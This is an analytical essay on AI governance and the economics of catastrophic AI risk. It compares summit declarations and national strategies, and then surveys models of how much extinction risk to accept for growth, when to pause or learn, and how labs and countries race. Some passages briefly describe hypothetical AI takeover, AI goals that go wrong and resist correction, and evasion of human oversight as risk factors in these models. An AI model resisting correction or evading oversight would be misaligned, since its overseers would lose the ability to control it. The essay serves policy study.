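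Britain accepted the growth plan's full list of measures, but the promised frontier AI bill has moved much more slowly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's first legislative programme, in July 2024, promised only to seek "appropriate legislation". Kyle said that November that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the bill to a later session of Parliament and were discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright. The government's main safety instrument therefore still depended on the companies' consent.

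### Joint declarations from Bletchley to the G20

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The attending countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Later summits had different hosts, titles and participants. The table compares each text's statements on growth and on the gravest dangers.

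| Text | Who endorsed it | Growth | Catastrophic harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Prosperity, as part of the opening case for AI | Named, with loss of control, biotechnology and cyberattack as worries |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU for the first; 27 and the EU for the second | Innovation and inclusion, as equals of safety | "Severe" risks, with a promise to work on thresholds |
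| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Access, fair markets, jobs and sustainability | Not named; safety appears in general terms |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | One of seven "pillars", with wide access to AI | Security and trust as one pillar, through voluntary measures |
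| AI Prosperity Compact (September 2026) | Open to individual countries | The main subject, with jobs and skills | Not named |

The Seoul summit produced the most specific commitments. Ministers there promised to help identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and named help with weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human oversight as two candidates. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Britain refused to sign it, partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech at the summit, J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation.

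The New Delhi declaration, which is not binding, fits the American position better. MeriTalk quotes a passage that stresses security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", and policy frameworks that enable innovation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He told delegates that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. Chinese officials share the concern for poorer countries, but want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

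*The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the G20 forum of major economies, emphasises growth the most. The United States hosted the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The text leaves a blank for a country's name, and each country that fills it in makes a voluntary pledge to invest in training workers for an economy with AI. The word "risk" appears once, in the phrase "risk-based approaches to AI deployment".

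These texts are not directly comparable, because the G20 Compact is only about work and a declaration that Russia, Iran and the United States can all sign will tend to avoid disputed subjects. The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI's dangers outside these texts. Phoenix reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's record of the meeting has little detail. The widely signed declarations may understate how much governments worry, but they show which concerns governments were willing to put in a shared public text.

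### What systematic comparison adds

*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), by Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, analyses 31 national strategies in two ways, which leaves less room for choosing convenient passages than comparing a handful of texts by hand. Papyshev and Yarime first read the documents and coded passages by what the state proposed to do. This gave 13 functions, such as research, regulation, education and national security, which they grouped under three roles: developing AI, controlling it and promoting it. They then ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and compared its results with their own coding.

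Every strategy included all three roles, in different proportions. East Asian and post-Soviet countries gave the most space to state-led development. EU countries emphasised control, while Britain, the United States and Ireland emphasised promotion, with private companies leading. The differences above follow roughly the same lines, so they probably predate the present governments.

The method measures how much space each subject gets, which is a rough guide to its priority. A government could set an absolute limit on risk in one sentence and write 40 pages about research grants. "Control" in this study also covers regulation and ethics in general, so a high score doesn't mean that a country was preparing for AI to escape human control. Most of the strategies came out before frontier models became a political issue.

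### Shared ends and missing numbers

China, the EU, Britain and the United States all want economic growth, wide use of AI and national security, and each has acknowledged in some official text that advanced AI could do very serious damage, but their priorities differ. American documents since 2025 put dominance over rivals first. China prioritizes spreading AI through its economy, provided the state can control it, and also makes a claim on behalf of poorer countries. The EU lists fundamental rights alongside the market in the opening article of a binding law. Britain puts growth first and treats the most serious dangers mainly as security problems.

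Their numerical targets favor AI adoption and computing capacity more heavily than their written goals do. Besides China's 70% and 90% targets and Britain's planned twentyfold increase in computing power, the EU decided in 2022 that at least three-quarters of its companies should be using AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. None of these governments has published a figure for the yearly chance of catastrophe it would accept. Under the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable models, each company defines what level of systemic risk is acceptable.

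This difference exists partly because adoption is much easier to measure than a small chance of disaster, but it still affects what officials do. A provincial governor in China who misses the 2027 adoption target will have to explain the shortfall to Beijing, whereas no similar figure will show that a governor has let a dangerous system spread until something goes wrong.

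## Economic models of how much risk to accept for growth

A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the acceptable level of risk that governments have left unstated, by measuring growth and extinction risk on a single scale of human welfare. Their estimates of the largest acceptable chance of human extinction range from about 1 in 100,000 to more than 90%. Most of the variation comes from a few assumptions about what people value.

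### A rule for when to stop

The simplest of these models comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and everyone faces a hazard rate *δ* of extinction. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society survives with probability e^(−*δT*), and each survivor then consumes *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) every year.

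Let *u*(*c*) be the yearly wellbeing, or utility, of a person who consumes *c*, and let death count as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best *T*.

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction *g*. This adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything at risk with probability *δ*, an expected loss of *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should continue while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when

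*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from the usual figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption.

Suppose AI brings growth (*g*) of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (*δ*). The ratio *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much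 as the one before.

If today's consumption equals 1, the two cases work out as follows.

| | Log utility | Coefficient of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 6 + ln *c* | 7 − 1/*c* |
| Value of a year of life | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Consumption when this value reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Chance of survival | 67% | 96% |

With log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it should stop after less than five years, having accepted a risk of about 4%, because utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. That utility is already 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

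The hazard rate matters just as much. At 2% a year, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, below the present value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

The rule also implies different choices for rich and poor people. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would readily accept the gamble, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and would refuse.

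Jones assumes that growth ends when the AI is switched off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, assumes the economy would still grow by 2% a year without the AI. With nearly logarithmic utility and the same 10% growth and 1% risk, this reduces the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

### When AI also lengthens lives

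In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble at the start and lets AI improve health as well as income. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, or 2% with mortality added.

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the total value of the future without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total becomes 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. Society should take the gamble if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the total rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

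Extra years of life do not lose value in this model the way extra consumption does. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would justify at most a 7.1% risk if it left mortality unchanged. A government that finds these models persuasive should therefore care much more about whether AI will cure diseases than about whether growth will reach 10% or 30%.

A government should also ask whether the cures depend on the dangerous system. If safer, specialised AI could produce most of them, people would live longer either way, and longer lives would no longer justify the risk of building the dangerous system.

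### The deaths that delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on longer life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

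Delaying the launch of superintelligence can make it safer, but people die in the meantime. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best delay at about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom's formula implies that in both cases the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch. If research halved the risk every year, each year of waiting would reduce the risk more, and the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 3%.

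These results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if people discount future years at 3%, the best choice is never to launch, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little.

In the more detailed versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the actual system. The value of such learning and the effect of rivals need separate models. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. He also concedes that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source could push the best launch date back considerably, since fewer people would die waiting. He does not estimate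 how likely such medicine is, although his case for haste depends on that likelihood. He adds that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones does not press the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

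His main argument uses the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. The risk is spread over a decade or two, so the amount worth spending each year is smaller, and it is smaller still if money cannot remove much of the danger.

In Jones's baseline, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of this risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

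When he changes one assumption at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP. He also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including a risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third.

Many of the zeros come from cases where spending does little good. The table changes only the effectiveness of spending from the baseline.

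| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Best yearly spending |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Nothing |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP |

Spending falls again in the last row because a smaller budget is enough to remove most of the risk. These effectiveness figures are assumptions, and a finance ministry would need better evidence before it committed a tenth of national output. It could learn a good deal from much smaller programmes, which most of Jones's simulations support.

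### Why similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions with much the same mathematics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.) They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, to a world with one, which either kills everyone at once or raises growth to about 30% a year.

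With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept a takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. Jones's limit with a coefficient of 2 was 4.9%, thousands of times higher.

Most of this gap comes from how the models value a year of life. Jones sets it at 6 years of consumption to match American data. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption against a subsistence level, at which utility is zero, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, which is hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety. Putting Jones's figure into their comparison, with growth and discounting unchanged, raises the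 limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner's welfare calculations also leave out the intermediate growth that, they acknowledge, powerful AI under human control could bring without the risk of a takeover. They argue that human decisions would slow the economy too much for explosive growth, so they compare the full gains of a takeover with a world of ordinary growth. If intermediate growth is possible, accepting the risk of a takeover looks worse, because society could get some of the gains without it.

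Each row below changes a single assumption.

| Calculation | Starting result | Changed assumption | New result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones: total risk accepted while AI runs | 33% | Coefficient of 2 instead of log utility | 4% |
| Jones: largest acceptable single gamble | 4.9% | AI halves mortality | 29% |
| Jones: yearly spending on safety | 15.8% of GDP | Baseline risk of 0.1% instead of 1% | Nothing |
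| Bostrom: timing with a 50% risk and no safety progress | Launch now | 3% discount rate | Never launch |
| Growiec and Prettner: largest acceptable single gamble | 0.28% | Log utility instead of a coefficient of 1.5 | 45% |

### The probabilities are guesses

None of these calculations provides evidence about how dangerous AI is. Jones describes his hazard rates of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", yet in his model the best choice is to use AI for 40 years at the lower rate and not at all at the higher one.

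Growiec and Prettner break the danger into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over with probability *p*₂. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability *p*₃, or they start out right but later go wrong and resist correction with probability *p*₄. Then

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is 19%. Dividing the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they use illustrative values of their own. Experts' published estimates of the total range from zero to nearly 100%.

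A limit on acceptable risk can be useful even when the true risk is unknown. An official who accepts Jones's 4.9% limit does not need to decide whether the risk is 20% or 60%, since both are too high. A limit is less useful when credible estimates fall on both sides of it, as they do for almost every limit the models produce. Jones's spending results are somewhat less sensitive to this uncertainty, because a modest safety budget is worthwhile across a wide range of risks. A third of his simulations call for no spending, but that share reflects the input ranges he chose and is not the probability that safety research is pointless.

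### Whether future people count

Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. If their lives count for even a little, the loss is much larger than the deaths of people alive today. In Jones's spending model, counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Jones shows that giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI does for health. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives too. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. The 91% figure therefore carries much less weight for anyone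 who doubts that a larger population is better in itself.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and tells readers in a note that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An elderly leader who wants to live longer might therefore choose a risk that would be unreasonable for the country.

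Governments give some weight to people not yet born, for example when they build flood defences, but they rarely give them full weight. A voter with a serious illness could reasonably object to a policy that did. The models can show how much the acceptable level of risk depends on the weight given to future people, but not what that weight should be.

### What consumption leaves out

The models measure a good life mainly by how much people consume and how long they live. Ruan (2026) objects in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that these measures leave out agency, relationships, meaning and how gains are shared. The gains from 10% annual growth could go mostly to the owners of AI companies. People could also become rich while losing any say over how their society develops, which many would regard as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

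Modelers can add some of these things. Bostrom gives extra weight to better years of life, and Growiec and Prettner treat permanent disempowerment as a form of doom. But the added weights are further guesses, and they don't fix a problem with the risk-aversion coefficient, which in these models describes both how people feel about gambling and how willing they are to trade consumption now for consumption later. Growiec and Prettner admit that attitudes to human extinction need not follow from either.

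Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. If they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower than his figures.

### Fat tails

All these models multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that such a sum can break down when extreme losses are not rare enough, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Scientists had limited evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they could not assign extremely small probabilities to extreme warming.

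Suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster cuts consumption to half its current level, a 5% chance that it cuts it to a quarter, and so on, with each further halving half as likely. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The expected value of a dollar saved for the disaster is then 0.10 × 4, plus 0.05 × 16, plus 0.025 × 64, and so on. These terms (0.4, 0.8, 1.6) keep doubling, so the total is infinite. This seems to imply that society should give up almost everything it has now to protect itself in the worst cases. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite.

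William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result requires special conditions. Probabilities must fall slowly enough as outcomes get worse, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman noted that analysts can restore a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit they choose.

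The AI models have such a limit, because they give death a utility of zero and the life it ends a finite value. Extinction is then an enormous but finite loss, so Weitzman's infinity does not arise. His warning about the choice of limit still applies, because lowering it from 430 years of consumption to 6 raised the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model from 0.28% to 16%. In Jones's model, log utility and unlimited consumption together make the benefits infinite, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a result he finds unappealing.

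Fat tails therefore give a government a reason to cap catastrophic risk directly and use the models to estimate how much growth the cap would prevent. Slower AI development may still not be safer, because a world without advanced AI also faces engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Their worst outcomes are just as hard to rule out, and AI might make either of them more or less likely.

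## Economic models of waiting, learning and rivalry

Jones's stopping rule treats the danger of AI as a known number. If a government can learn about the danger over time, it may have a reason to wait even when it would accept today's risk. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how people learn and on what rivals do in the meantime.

### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, sectors that have switched try to go back, but some get stuck. Each stuck sector suffers damage proportional to the new technology's capability, so the damage grows as the technology improves.

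In this model society learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

*N* − *O* > *pλs* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*₀) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*₁)].

*O* and *N* are the sector's output with the old and new technology, *g*₀ and *g*₁ are their growth rates, and *r* is the discount rate. The chance that the new technology is heading for disaster is *p*, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *s* is the chance of getting stuck, and *d* is damage as a multiple of output. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's future output plus the net damage from the new one.

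The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first. Adoption then speeds up because *p* falls by a similar percentage each year, and each halving roughly doubles the potential net damage that is acceptable in a sector.

A more productive technology can call for slower adoption. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also raises the value of the technology's benefits, but waiting gives up only a few early years of them, whereas a sector stuck with the technology suffers the damage permanently.

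In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is heading for disaster, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula then gives these paths:

| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that grows 3.8% a year |
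| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier because the technology soon outperforms the old one, but full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. AI use is already well ahead of either path.

In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the damage they don't bear would correct this, but officials would need a separate rate for each sector. A cruder rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this can still improve on no regulation. They also concede that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

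### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changes one assumption: people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 3 in each period. There are two periods, and the second counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that society could then stop. At a 45% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.35. But the 55% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit in the second period is worth about 0.50 today. This is more than the expected loss, so society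 should adopt AI in full in the first period.

If nobody can undo adoption, the answer changes:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use without learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious. A mild pessimist, who would otherwise have refused, should run a large trial.

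The disagreement is therefore about whether harms appear without wide use. Gans calls learning without wide use "lab learning" and expects it to work when a technology behaves the same way in tests as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. He trusts it less when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, for example when students stop trying because a chatbot can write their essays.

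Records of past AI harms would help settle this. For each harm, researchers could check whether testers found it before release, how many people were using the system when it appeared, and how long the developer took to stop it. The case for waiting would be stronger if testers had found most serious harms before release, while Gans's case would be stronger if harms had appeared only at scale and developers had quickly reversed them. The answer probably differs by type of harm. Wide use is a reasonable way to learn about cheating in schools, but a terrible way to learn whether a model can help start a pandemic or cause human extinction.

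### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, an AI company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

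In this model, the regulator should cap how much the company can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows, and it doesn't penalize the company for staying below the cap. If a company inclined to take risks still scales up more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon, and society gains from its caution.

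This rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

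### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Some proposals for pacing combine a cap on monthly risk with a limit on delay, which is meant to keep a rival from catching up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can meet both limits. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

Li Gan takes most of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan notes that other estimates of the risk range from about 5% to 25%. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

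The final model's monthly hazard before any safety work is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. If all of a lab's computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months allowed. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, however, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within 30 months.

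Under the policy he proposes, the lab does only safety research for the first year. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

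Gan advises regulators to find out how unproductive safety research could plausibly be before promising anything. If research produces nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because dangerous models stay in use longer at each stage. The results also assume that lessons from today's models protect later ones. If half of that knowledge goes out of date along the way, the proposed policy requires research to be more productive than in Gan's baseline.

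### One rule for every lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs. A catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins them all, but arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
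| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen for their joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule for all, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under a joint rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference between these thresholds comes from the prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the risk it adds.

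The implied policy is a limit on capability research that binds every lab. Restraint by one lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partially, and under some prize structures they speed up when it slows down slightly. Better safety work alone also has a smaller benefit, because the labs respond by racing faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which requires audits but doesn't limit the speed of research, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

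Gan chose the size of the prize effect so that the racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research, rather than measuring it. The 69-month figure also does not account for foreign rivals, and the last row of the table shows how much of the benefit disappears once those rivals limit the delay.

### If a rival will build it anyway

In this example, two countries can each develop AI fast or carefully, and the technology is worth 200 in total. If both choose the same pace, each expects to gain 100. If only one is fast, it expects 180 and the other 20. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 20% if both are. In a disaster, each country loses its gains and also the amount in the left-hand column. The other columns show a country's expected payoff.

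| Cost of a disaster to each country | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 123 | −13 | 40 |
| 600 | 100 | 63 | −73 | −40 |
| 2,000 | 100 | −147 | −283 | −320 |

When a disaster lowers a country's payoff by 200, each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both end up with a payoff of 40 and a 20% risk of disaster, although both would prefer a payoff of 100 and no risk. If one country held back, the risk would fall to 15%, but that country would be worse off and its rival would still go fast.

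At 600, each country does best by copying the other. Neither has a reason to speed up while both are careful, but once both are racing, neither can safely stop alone, even though both expect to lose from the race. Restraint helps most here, because a country that visibly and irrevocably commits to being careful gives its rival a reason to follow. At 2,000, each country holds back even if the other does not.

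All of this depends on a country's restraint lowering the total risk. If one fast programme is as dangerous as two, a country that is careful while its rival is fast gives up 64 in expected gains and is no safer, however bad the disaster would be. If the rival's programme is also more dangerous than its own, restraint can raise the risk by letting the rival finish first.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the AI race on the case where restraint makes no difference. Let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

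leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*; follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether or not a country leads, so it doesn't affect the choice, and leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*. With *I* = 10, *π* = 80% and *D* = 500, countries start to race once the technology is worth 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until it is worth 137.5. David Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the top of this range to 262.5, but countries still start to race at 12.5.

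Tan proposes to remedy this by making the leader liable for the damage or by sharing the prize. With these numbers, the region disappears if the loser receives at least 48% of the gains.

I think Tan's result is narrower than its name suggests. He compares leading with following when someone is certain to deploy, so he leaves out the possibility that both sides wait. He acknowledges that joint restraint is stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where countries choose before the race begins, if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

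In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also find that danger can deter racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe. Endless racing occurs when the risk is low but is ruled out when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, every equilibrium with low trust ends in disaster.

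*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

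In this model, when there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes the race safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. This complicates the case for limiting computing power. If one firm credibly promises to go slowly, its competitors slow down too, and a cautious government project can have a similar effect.

### The case for racing and the case for joint restraint

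The case for racing is strongest for a country that has good reason to think its own programme is safer. Tan calls the extra benefit of being first the "saviour premium", which equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in the two programmes' probabilities of being safe. If the home programme is 90% likely to be safe, the rival's is 80% likely and a disaster would cause a loss of 600, the premium is 60. The premium grows with the size of the loss, so a government that fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry. The argument is sound if the home programme really is safer and the rival will not stop. But both sides can believe their own programme is safer, and then each deploys earlier than it otherwise would, with less time for safety research.

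Even if a rival would build transformative AI anyway, how soon it does so depends partly on the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less to copy. In this model, racing ahead would therefore speed up the rival. The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions, though, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

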